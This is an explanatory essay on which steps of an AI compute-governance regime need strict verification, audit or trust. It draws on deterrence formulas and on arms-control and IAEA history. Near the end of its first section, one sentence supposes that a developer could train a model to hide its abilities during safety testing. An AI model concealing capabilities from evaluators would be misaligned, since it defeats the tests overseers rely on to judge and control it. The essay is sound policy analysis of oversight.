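# Which steps of an AI governance regime need to be verifiable

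## Verified, audited and trusted steps in AI oversight

An AI governance regime is a set of rules on how organisations build and use AI, and ways to check whether they follow them. The rules may come from national law, treaties between states or company promises. Every regime consists of a series of steps, and at each one its designers decide how far to rely on the organisation they oversee. They can demand proof that would convince an adversary, send in an auditor, or accept a signed statement. Proof is usually the most expensive option and exposes the most secrets, so designers have reason to reserve it for the steps where the rule would fail without it.

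An AI governance regime might require approval for any training run above a set amount of compute. Compute is the processing work done by AI chips, counted in arithmetic operations or chip-hours. Training sets a model's weights, the large set of numbers that determines how it responds. Inference runs the finished model to produce output. Both use the same chips, and a chip that is busy with one job is not available for another.

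Rule-makers focus on compute because it is physical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that advanced AI requires compute, that inspectors can count and measure it, and that chips, unlike data and algorithms, are hard to copy. Supply is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. There is less agreement on where to set limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them require an authority's approval before training starts. Four set an amount of compute above which nobody may train at all, and those amounts vary a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

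The rule takes one line to write. To know that everyone is keeping it, a regulator has to get all of the following right:

- Chip inventory: how many AI chips exist, and who holds them.
- Hidden sites: whether any large group of chips sits somewhere the regulator does not know about.
- Use of known chips: whether the jobs that operators report account for all the work their chips did.
- Content of the run: whether the training that took place matches the description in the application.
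- Safety tests: where approval depends on test results, whether those results come from the real model showing its full abilities.
- Deployment: whether the model that serves users is the one that passed.
- Reporting: whether operators disclose accidents and changes of plan that no outsider would notice.
- Response to a breach: whether anyone acts on a finding, and soon enough to matter.

### What each kind of check assumes

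Verification, in the strict sense, means checking a claim by methods that work even if the party making it wants to deceive. In an audit, an outsider examines records, systems and staff, relying partly on the audited party for access and honest records. An audit can work despite carelessness and some distortion, but a complete and consistent set of false records can defeat it. At a trusted step, the regime accepts a party's word or good conduct without an independent check, assuming that the party is honest or that lying is not worth the trouble.

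Many writers use "verification" more loosely. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, applies it to any process by which states can assess one another's compliance. The UN Scientific Advisory Board counts human-led audits, which "require some access and trust", among four ways to verify, along with hard-to-falsify software records, hardware mechanisms and whistleblower protection. This loose usage can obscure the difference between a sound audit and proof of compliance. An auditor may correctly find that a company's logs are accurate for the cluster they describe, yet miss a violation on a second cluster that the company never disclosed.

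The same instrument can be used for auditing or verification. A power meter that the operator installs and reads provides records for an audit. It becomes a means of verification once both sides have inspected it and any tampering would be evident. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats the difference as one of degree and sets out four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is an audit of a single system over a few weeks, with limited access to non-public information. At the second level, auditors spend months, interview staff and read extensive internal documents. The highest is continuous, "treaty-grade" checking designed to detect active deception.

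Some rules can be verified with almost no special tools. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, compares a parent checking that a child has brushed their teeth with a government checking a nuclear-armed rival. The parent can see the evidence directly, but the government needs many tools because its evidence is incomplete, sensitive and often deliberately obscured. He places AI near the arms-control end, but this is a judgment about the field as a whole, and individual steps vary a great deal.

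In computer science, the prover is the party that must show compliance, and the verifier is the party it must convince. In AI the prover nearly always has something to protect, such as weights that were very expensive to produce. A commitment helps with this by giving the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint that ties the prover to a file without revealing it. A company computes the fingerprint when a run ends and gives it to the verifier. Months later, inside a facility that both sides have secured, the company produces the file, and software recomputes the fingerprint and compares the two. A match shows that this is the file the company committed to, but not that the file was an accurate record, so Harack and colleagues want the verifier to see how and when the hardware generates the fingerprints.

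### Four claims behind compliance

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reduce the long list of steps to four claims. Operators first declare which large groups of chips they own and what they use them for. The verifier then has to establish that:

- 1A: the declarations of use are accurate, so that models and outputs came about as the operator says.
- 1B: the uses, taken as described, comply with the rule.
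- 2A: no undeclared large-scale work takes place at the sites the verifier knows about.
- 2B: no undeclared large clusters exist, whether inside a known data center or somewhere else.

Claim 1B covers rule-breaking that is truthfully declared, for example when a company openly declares a run and hopes nobody will notice that it never had approval. Together, the four claims cover every way a large breach could happen. A declared use of chips can break the rule only if the declaration is false or if it truthfully describes something forbidden. An undeclared use must happen either on chips the verifier knows about or on chips it doesn't.

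An operator could still exceed the limit by staying just under it in two places, with some unreported work at a known site and some at a hidden one, and combining the results. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer to prevent this. If the rule forbids undeclared runs above 100 units of compute, the verifier looks for anything above 50 in each place, so two amounts that both escape notice cannot add up to more than 100.

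The steps of the approval rule map fairly well onto the four claims. Chip inventory and the search for hidden sites serve 2B. Accounting for known chips serves 2A, as the verifier checks that the reported workloads, meaning the jobs run on the chips, add up to all the work those chips could have done. The content of the run belongs to 1A and the safety tests mostly to 1B. Deployment raises all four claims again, because inference also uses compute, and an operator can declare, misdescribe or hide that use. Reporting supplies the declarations, which make the verifier's work much easier because a single discrepancy is enough to expose a problem. Response falls outside the scheme because it is a matter of enforcement.

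A company that wants to show a customer that a particular model came from a particular run needs only 1A. The approval rule needs all four claims because it requires showing that nobody, anywhere, carried out an unapproved run of this size. Even then, the scheme covers only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Below that scale, it is hard to distinguish a small breach from noise using methods that rely on sampling and estimates. Full proof of compliance would not establish whether the limit was in the right place, a problem that Baker and colleagues deliberately set aside.

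### How much detection deters

Harack and colleagues observe that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. How much less than certainty will do depends on what a cheat stands to win and lose. Call the gain from an undetected breach G, the loss if caught L, and the detection probability p, and measure both G and L against the value of complying. With probability 1 − p the breach succeeds and brings G; with probability p it fails and costs L. Its expected value is (1 − p)G − pL. A breach does not pay when that sum is below zero, which rearranges to:

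p > G / (G + L)

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, reaches the same condition for a state under an arms control treaty. A party that would gain nine times what it could lose (G = 9, L = 1) is deterred only if the chance of detection, p, is above 0.9. If gain and loss are equal, p above 0.5 is enough. Larger penalties reduce the detection rate needed. If G stays at 9 and L rises to 81, any p above 0.1 deters. A government that can fine a company heavily or jail its managers can therefore rely on less thorough checks than two rival states can, because the states have no court to punish violations.

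Avenhaus illustrates the trade-off with ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. A passenger who rides without a ticket saves the fare but pays a fine if caught. Fare-dodging stops being attractive once the share of rides that inspectors check reaches the fare divided by the fine, so if the fine is twenty times the fare, inspectors need to check one ride in twenty. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors took in only about half of what they cost. The fines collected are a poor measure of the inspectors' worth, because if they checked every passenger, everyone would pay the fare and there would be no fines. Similarly, an AI inspectorate might find few breaches because it deters them or because it fails to detect them, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

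The loss L depends on how the verifier responds. If the verifier acts on a finding with probability r, and a breach that it detects but does not answer benefits the violator as much as an undetected one, then p × r has to exceed G / (G + L). With equal gain and loss and a 60% chance of a response, the verifier needs to detect more than 83% of breaches, compared with 50% if a response were certain. Baker and colleagues list possible responses, from requests for clarification through temporary pauses of a cluster to sanctions. Refusing to cooperate also has to count against a party, because otherwise a violator would do best to refuse. They note that nuclear non-proliferation practice presumes a violation when a party refuses.

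False alarms raise the threshold, because compliance is worth less to a party that expects to suffer for breaches it did not commit. Avenhaus's version of the condition becomes p > (G + aF) / (G + L), where a is the probability of a false alarm and F is the harm it does to the accused. A detector that catches more breaches can therefore still weaken deterrence if it also raises more false alarms.

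In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause in frontier AI development between a leading country and a follower. In his example, a pause that both keep is worth 2.5 to each, a secret advance that goes unanswered is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 over compliance if it escapes notice and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so cheating stops paying once the chance of detection exceeds 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%. These payoffs are illustrative, and different ones would move the figure, but the example shows a weakness in deterrence as a standard. At 32% detection, a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. That may be acceptable if the worry is a slow erosion of compliance, but not if one breach could do irreversible harm or if the designers have misjudged what the other side wants. By Gan's formula, holding a cheat's chance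 of success to 5% would take roughly eight times as much monitoring, far more than either country in his example would agree to pay for.

Gan's p is also the probability of catching a breach within a time limit. At the start of the pause, the leader has 12 months to catch a secret advance before the follower overtakes the leader. Installed compute keeps growing during the pause, and after two years the window has shrunk to 5.7 months. The same monitoring effort then has about a 17% chance of catching the advance in time, down from 32% at the start.

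### Combining checks

Few single methods reach the higher thresholds, so designers combine several; Baker and colleagues' scheme, for example, has six largely independent layers. If two independent checks each catch half of all breaches, a cheat escapes both with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so together they catch 0.75 of breaches. Three such checks catch 0.875 and four about 0.94. Two checks are therefore more than enough where gain equals loss, but it takes four to deter the party with nine times more to gain. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a cheat who can get past one mechanism 20% of the time and another 5% of the time gets past both only 1% of the time.

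The multiplication holds only if the checks fail for unrelated reasons. For example, both checks might use data from the same sensors, which the operator has found a way to corrupt in 40% of cases. When the sensors are sound, each check catches five breaches in six, so each alone catches half of all breaches. Together they catch about 58%, rather than the 75% expected if their failures were unrelated. Adding more checks on the same sensors can never raise the total above 60%, because they would all miss the breaches where the sensors are corrupted.

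Shared weaknesses are easy to overlook because the checks that have them can look quite different. Staff interviews and a whistleblower program both fail if a government picks loyal people for the sensitive work or frightens the rest into silence. Two programs that analyse a chip's activity log both depend on the chip recording its activity accurately. A designer therefore adds more protection with a mediocre check that relies on something new than with a good one that relies on the same thing as the existing checks. Adding checks can also increase the risk of false accusations. If either of two checks can raise the alarm and each errs 5% of the time, compliant operators face nearly a 10% chance of being falsely accused.

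### Paths to a breach

Each way of breaking the approval rule involves some of its steps and avoids others. One way is to use a hidden site, which requires obtaining chips that no inventory lists and keeping the building from being noticed. Another is to use a known data center and hide what part of it is being used for. A third is to apply for approval and misrepresent the model during its tests.

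Each check on a path adds to the chance of detecting a cheat who takes it, but a cheat who can choose between paths will take the one with the lowest risk. Baker and colleagues conclude that a regime is about as strong as its weakest claim. For example, the inventory might catch 60% of attempts to divert enough chips for a hidden site, and the search for hidden buildings might find 50% of the sites. If the two checks are independent, that path carries an 80% risk of detection. But if the cheat could instead make an unreported run on known chips, and the accounting of those chips catches only 30% of such runs, the regime's detection probability is 30%. Improving the search for hidden buildings to 99% would not change that figure, while improving the accounting to 70% would more than double it.

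Not every step needs proof. A strong check on one step can protect a rule while the other steps are left to audit or trust, but only if there is no way around that step. Harack and colleagues similarly argue that strict control of one stage, such as the making of specialised chips, can simplify every later stage.

It is hard to find a step that every path shares. Chip manufacture comes close because there are so few factories, but controls on new chips don't cover the ones already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that much of the remainder is traceable too, but that would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They warn that if nobody can find hidden sites, the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to disclose. Public deployment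 is another candidate, but whether a step is shared depends on the cheat's goal. A company that wants customers must eventually release its model to them, while a state that wants the model for cyberattacks or its own research never has to release it.

Coverage works the same way. Harack and colleagues ask how worried a verifier should be if a foolproof system covers 80% of a state's hardware. They leave the answer to politics, but part of it can be calculated. A forbidden run that needs 50% of the state's chips won't fit on the unmonitored 20%, but four runs that need 5% each could fit there at once.

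### Questions for each step

The first question is who gains by cheating, because that determines the gain, G, which varies from step to step. A developer in a race has much to gain from understating a training run. A chip maker that misreports a sale may gain only the price of the order, which a moderate fine can outweigh.

Trust carries little risk where the evidence of a breach is in the open, because outsiders would soon discover a lie. Satellites can detect a very large data center but not the computation inside it. Baker and colleagues describe a large leap from locating a site to determining what it does.

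Steps differ in how soon someone must see what the prover did. The prover acts, commits to a record and later lets the verifier check it, and any penalty comes after that. Harack and colleagues expect verifiers to want short gaps between these events, and provers to prefer long ones that ease their security concerns. A gap of a year may be tolerable for a rule that a fine can enforce afterwards, but in Gan's example it would use up all the time available to respond.

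Checking can expose the secrets of the party being checked, but some disclosures are less sensitive than others. Disclosing a list of data centers reveals much less than disclosing the weights and algorithms inside them, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Checking can also expose the verifier's secrets. A test for knowledge of biological weapons may contain such knowledge, and Harack notes that a prover who has seen the test questions can prepare a model to pass them. Where exposure is the obstacle, the choice may be between a privacy-preserving method that still needs development and an audit that is available now.

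Whether a step needs to be verified depends partly on whether another step would catch a breach. If a rule bans certain training data, inspectors may not need to check every file, because they can test the finished model for abilities it could only have learned from that data. An audit of the training data can then be enough, provided the later test does not depend on the same records. If the developer can train the model to hide those abilities during testing, the training data needs to be verified separately.

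## What arms treaties checked and what they left unchecked

The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades negotiating limits on their weapons, and each assumed that the other would cheat if it could. Their treaties are a long record of governments deciding, one item at a time, what they had to check and what they could leave alone. At first they relied on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, used without the other side's cooperation. Inspectors came later, and only for some weapons. Five agreements cover the range from no checking at all to inspectors posted outside a missile factory:

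| Agreement | What it limited | What the other side could observe | What it left to trust or left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Fallout, flashes and sound, detected from abroad | Underground tests, which stayed legal |
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles | Silos and submarines, photographed by satellite | The number of warheads on each missile |
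| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | Only what a state's own intelligence could find | Almost everything |
| INF Treaty (1987) | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The destruction of declared missiles, declared bases, and the exits of one factory on each side | Hidden stocks, and the warheads, which their owners kept |
| New START (2010) | Deployed long-range warheads, missiles and bombers | Regular data, notifications and up to 18 inspections a year | Stored warheads, short-range weapons and real bomber loads |

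### The 1963 test ban

A nuclear explosion in the air spreads debris that other countries can collect, and distant instruments can detect an explosion under water. A tremor may be the only sign of a deep underground explosion that can be detected from a distance, and the seismometers of the early 1960s could not always tell a small test from an earthquake. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported the US position that a country could conceal underground tests below about five kilotons. A ban on all tests therefore seemed to require inspectors who could visit the site of a suspicious tremor, and the United States and the Soviet Union argued over how many visits to allow each year.

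In 1963 Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, reminded the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that the West had lowered its demand from about twenty inspections a year to seven. Their message, in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, called the gap between seven and the Soviet offer of three "real and substantial" but not impossible to resolve. An April press report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, described a compromise of about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. Khrushchev withdrew his offer in July. According to the Office of the Historian's *338. Editorial Note*, the American and British negotiators replied that they still preferred a complete test ban but would accept a ban in three environments without inspection.

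The difference between three and seven visits could determine whether inspections deterred cheating. Suppose seismometers leave 50 unexplained tremors a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose which ones to visit at random. Seven visits would have about a 55% chance of reaching at least one test, while three would have about a 28% chance. If a country would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating undetected, deterring it takes a 50% chance of detection, which only the seven visits would provide. Neither quota would be likely to catch a single test, which seven visits would reach 14% of the time and three visits 6%.

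The calculation depends on guesses about how many tremors stay unexplained and how many tests a cheat would need, and governments could guess differently. Mark Daley, a Canadian professor and university AI officer, draws a lesson for AI from the episode in *Proving the Negative* (2026). He argues that neither number came from a technical expert and that each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

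The negotiators reached a treaty by leaving out underground tests, the one category that required inspectors. The treaty ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests and the resulting fallout, which the National Security Archive counts as a significant success for public health. But it did little to slow weapons development, because it made underground testing routine.

### Counting launchers in place of warheads

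The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced two agreements in 1972, known together as SALT I. One restricted missile defences. The other, the Interim Agreement, froze each side's number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Launchers on land were silos, reinforced shafts that took months to build and could not be moved, so a satellite making regular passes would see a new one long before it was ready. The other launchers were on submarines, which were built in known shipyards. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) compares the agreement with a similar freeze proposal that failed in 1964. It attributes the different outcome to satellites, which had since improved enough for each side to check the other without entering its territory.

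The agreement also protected the satellites. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or impede them through deliberate concealment. A state that hid its silos would therefore break the agreement even if it had a legal number of them, and the other side could object without proving what was hidden.

Warheads do the damage, however, and satellites could not see how many each missile carried. The United States was already fitting some of its missiles with several warheads that could each strike a different target. It eventually put Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, into 550 of its silos. Those silos still counted as 550 launchers under the agreement, but they now held 1,650 warheads. The Soviet Union did the same a few years later, and its largest missile, the SS-18, could carry up to ten. With launchers frozen, adding warheads was the obvious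 way to expand, and both arsenals grew rapidly without either government breaking the agreement.

Later negotiators tried to close this gap with rules that linked warheads to something visible. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, relied on flight tests, which the other side could follow by radar and radio. Once a state had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile. START I, signed in 1991, counted an agreed number of warheads for each deployed missile and bomber, depending on its type. Such rules can overstate how many warheads a missile carries, but they prevent a state from gaining an advantage by secretly loading extra warheads.

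Before satellites, in the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited battleships, which the United States regarded as "easy to count and difficult to hide", but failed to limit aircraft. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to how much spies and newspapers could find out. Shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, while a civilian aircraft factory could quickly switch to making bombers. The limits on battleships held until the mid-1930s, and the powers competed freely in everything else.

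### Inspectors at the factory gate

Satellites could not reliably count the missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, because they were smaller than the missiles in silos and their launchers were vehicles that could move at night. The treaty abolished the whole class, which made checking easier because a single missile anywhere violates a complete ban, whereas an inspector checking a limit of 100 who sees one missile still has to count the rest.

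The two sides exchanged lists of their missiles and bases, and inspectors visited the bases to check the lists. By mid-1991, they had watched crews burn, crush or blow up 2,692 missiles. To catch new production, each side stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and at Magna in Utah. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes how the Americans at Votkinsk X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile. The Votkinsk factory made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that the SS-25's first stage was identical to that of the banned SS-20. Inspectors who only measured the outside of a first stage could not have told which missile it belonged to.

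This system left several things unchecked. Owners could remove and keep a missile's nuclear warheads and guidance equipment before destroying the missile, so the treaty reduced the number of missiles but not the number of warheads. Inspectors had no right to search places that neither side had declared. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it held SS-23 missiles, a banned type that the Soviet Union had supplied earlier and left off its lists. The treaty also ended inspections in 2001, although its ban was permanent. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

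### Transparency against security

The United States had first asked for far more access, proposing "anytime, anywhere" inspections of any missile-related facility when the INF talks opened in the early 1980s. The Soviet Union refused because it expected inspectors to study weapons the treaty did not cover. US officials later concluded that they could not accept the proposal either, because it would have given Soviet inspectors the same right to look at American stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

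Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security tradeoff and regard it as the main reason why arms control is rare. Their model has one state that might arm in secret and a rival that watches it. The rival rewards compliance with a better bargain, paid for out of what both sides save by not racing, and withdraws the reward if it learns of cheating. Without the discounting of future gains, the condition for compliance is:

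(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λB − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret work produces the new weapon, and τ is the chance that the rival notices a round that has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the rival can offer, B is what the weapon would be worth to the cheater compared with the collapse of the deal, and k is the cost of the work. If λ = 0.1, S = 2, B = 10 and k = 0.1, the rival has to notice about 39% of unsuccessful rounds. If the weapon is worth half as much, 11% is enough. Where satellites and spies already detect the required share, the two sides can agree without inspections, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in SALT I.

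Where they do not, the state has to open itself to inspectors, which raises τ but also reveals other things to the rival. The second requirement is that the rival must not learn so much that it would do better to break the deal and exploit what it has seen. If meeting the first requirement takes more openness than the second allows, no inspection scheme will produce an agreement. The INF negotiators found a level of openness that met both requirements. They limited permanent monitoring to a single production site on each side, and the Americans developed a sensor that could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both governments signed knowing that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

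In the 1990s, Saddam Hussein's government kept obstructing weapons inspectors in Iraq even though it had dismantled its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. According to Coe and Vaynman, most of the obstruction involved his palaces and the security office that protected him. Inspectors had good reason to examine that office because it had also concealed the weapons programmes. But the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow Saddam and could use what the inspectors learned. Washington took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. For AI, Baker and colleagues recommend treating refusal as a violation. That rule is safer when inspections reveal little beyond compliance, because an innocent party then has less reason to refuse.

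### New START and its end

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, counted warheads more directly than any earlier treaty. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The parties exchanged data on their forces twice a year, gave every missile and bomber its own identification number, and notified each other when they moved or destroyed one. Inspectors could go to a base on short notice, choose a missile and count the warheads on it. The hosts could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their shape.

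The inspections covered only a sample, but a discrepancy at one base would cast doubt on the whole declaration. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start* reported that Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary in the negotiations, told the Senate that each side would know the other could find gaps between reports and reality. Critics of New START pointed out that it allowed only 18 inspections a year, down from 28 under START I, and that the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk had ended. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that ten of the new inspections each covered what had previously taken two, and that the number of Russian-side sites had fallen from 70 to 35. By those figures, coverage rose from 0.4 inspections per site a year to the equivalent of 0.8.

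Bombers were the exception to the direct count. Each one counted as a single warhead although it could carry 16 to 20. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that both countries normally kept bomber weapons in storage, so inspectors would have found nothing on the aircraft to count. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) called the rule "fake" because it let each side have far more warheads than the official limit. Fifty bombers would count as 50 warheads but could carry 800 to 1,000. The treaty also left out warheads in storage and all short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States.

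New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and both sides went back to relying mainly on national technical means. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia had offered to observe the main limits for another year and that Washington never formally answered. Russia then declared that it would stay within them as long as the United States did. Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, denied any informal agreement, according to RFE/RL.

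The United States wants a broader treaty that covers Russia's short-range weapons and China's growing arsenal. On November 19, 2026, after a meeting in Shenzhen, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps toward limits. As of early December, there is no binding cap on American or Russian strategic weapons, and nobody has a right to inspect them.

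### A ban without checks

The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors and requires no proof that members have destroyed their stocks. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members can veto a response. This arrangement is more common than one would expect from the nuclear treaties. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% of all arms control agreements have no oversight.

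The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and many of its officials thought such weapons had little military use. In terms of the deterrence condition, they assumed that the gain from cheating was small. But the Soviet leadership signed the convention and then built a far larger programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the scale of the programme became clear only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

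Inspectors might have made such a programme harder to run, but their job would have been difficult. The convention permits dangerous organisms for peaceful and protective purposes, so an inspector has to judge a laboratory's purpose as well as its contents. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how the mixing of civilian and military uses affects the prospects for agreements. Daley uses its comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. A silo has one purpose and stands apart from civilian life, whereas a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or weapons, and the building around it may hold unrelated commercial secrets. Negotiations on adding inspections to the convention collapsed in 2001 after disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. Daley thinks the technology made these disputes harder to settle, though he does not consider it the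 only cause.

### Adequate verification

None of these arrangements could catch every breach, and American officials developed a standard that did not require it. Harold Brown, the US defense secretary, gave the classic statement of this standard when he defended SALT II before the Senate in 1979. He called verification adequate if the United States could identify cheating large enough to pose a significant risk, and do so in time to mount a sufficient response. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, applied nearly the same test to the INF Treaty in 1988, calling it "effective" verification. He added that the response should deny the other side the benefit of its violation. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes the standard similarly, as confidence in detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat.

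The standard depends on how large a violation must be to matter and how long it would take, and both made missiles easier to verify. One extra silo hardly matters when each side has more than a thousand, and a state that wanted a few hundred more would have needed years of digging that the other side's satellites could see. In January 2025 the State Department judged that Russia might have exceeded New START's limit of 1,550 warheads by a small number during parts of 2024. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* quotes the department's high-confidence finding that Russia had not engaged in any "large-scale activity" above the limits. Thirty extra warheads would be about 2% of the limit and would not change the outcome of a war. Even without inspections, American intelligence could apparently still rule out a breach large enough to do so.

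One objection is that someone has to decide what counts as significant. Daley draws on a history of nuclear verification by the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who found that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable answers but still leaves more than one. In the test ban debates, physicists showed that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion. Opponents of a ban assumed the conditions most favorable to muffling and concluded that no ban was verifiable. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig such a cavity unnoticed. Both sides had real physics behind them, so physics alone could not settle which standard to adopt.

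Small violations may also matter for what they reveal about the other side. A government that ignores them could encourage larger ones, and many minor breaches can add up. When Secretary of State James Baker presented START I to the Senate in 1992, he added a requirement that verification also detect patterns of marginal violations. This addition answers part of the objection, but it again requires the more thorough checking that the original standard was meant to avoid.

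The standard also assumes that a government will respond once it detects a violation. The strategist Fred Iklé questioned this in his 1961 essay "After Detection—What?", arguing that a violator may expect its victim to hesitate, dispute the evidence or prefer to keep the treaty alive. The INF Treaty's later history partly supports him. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty. After five years of protests and sanctions, Russia still had the missile and the treaty had ended.

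### What carries over to AI

Several writers have applied this history to AI, and they disagree about how much of it transfers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is fairly optimistic, concluding that preparation could make the difficulties of checking an AI treaty no greater than those nuclear negotiators handled. The preparation would include methods for inspecting chips without exposing secrets, and an early, incomplete system that governments could expand once they had the political will.

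In *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda 2026), the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda and James McKeon complain that AI writers confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that nuclear material inside a country stays in civilian use, while arms control verification lets states check limits they have agreed with one another. An AI regime may need both, but arms control verification has no general template, and its form depends on what the parties negotiate. Panda and McKeon also observe that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, though the available technology set limits too. They warn against planning for the worst case and advise experts to settle definitions and do the technical work before a political opening appears.

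There are precedents for starting verification work early. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and in 1990 both countries ratified a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests. Daley points to an international group of scientists who spent two decades developing the monitoring system that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He doubts that AI allows that much time, and he proposes short rounds of joint testing to find out what a monitoring system can detect, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

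Daley's larger worry is that the problems of arms control make one another worse. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand a higher standard, which requires more access. AI speeds up this cycle because it can extract more information from the same data. A series of simple reports about chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival can store the reports and analyse them again later with better tools. Daley wants monitoring channels that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected party check what the other side collected and kept. The INF sensor did something similar for one kind of missile at one gate. Daley considers this unproven for large computing clusters against a hostile state.

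He calls the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear treaties depended on each side being able to destroy the other whatever happened, which made a modest lead worth little. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leading country would have much less reason to accept limits, and better monitoring would not change that. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) goes further and calls it a category error to apply the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control to AI, which it describes as a general-purpose capability. This objection is stronger against limits on AI itself than against limits on chips and data centers, which inspectors can count.

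A limit on training compute nevertheless has the same weakness as a limit on launchers. It restricts a visible proxy for the danger, and the relation between the two can change. Better training methods get more capability from the same compute, much as multiple warheads got more destructive power from the same silo. If training efficiency doubled every year, then after three years a run just below the limit would achieve what had once taken eight times as much compute. Daley adds that a model can gain abilities from extra computation while it is answering, with no new training run to count. The negotiators of SALT II and START I adjusted their counting rules to keep up with changes in missiles, and an AI agreement would have to revise its threshold too, probably more often.

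The analogy is weakest once training is over. A model is a file that its owner can copy quickly and keep on ordinary storage, with no silo for a satellite to detect. INF inspectors could watch a crew destroy a missile and know that there was one fewer, but an inspector who watches a company delete a model learns only that one copy is gone. Daley therefore argues that a regime which discovers a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Under Brown's standard, the time to respond would run out at about the moment training finished, so the checks would have to work while the chips were still running.

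## Nuclear safeguards and the accounting of material

Arms treaties between rival powers mostly limited finished weapons, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the plutonium and uranium needed to build them. It sent out its first inspectors in 1962. Since 1970 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has required states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA checks, known as safeguards, on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

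Inspectors cannot measure everything at so many sites, so the agency has set numbers for how large a violation must be to matter and how soon someone must notice it. Harold Brown answered the same question only in words.

### Quantities, deadlines and probabilities

The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20% of the isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for losses during processing.

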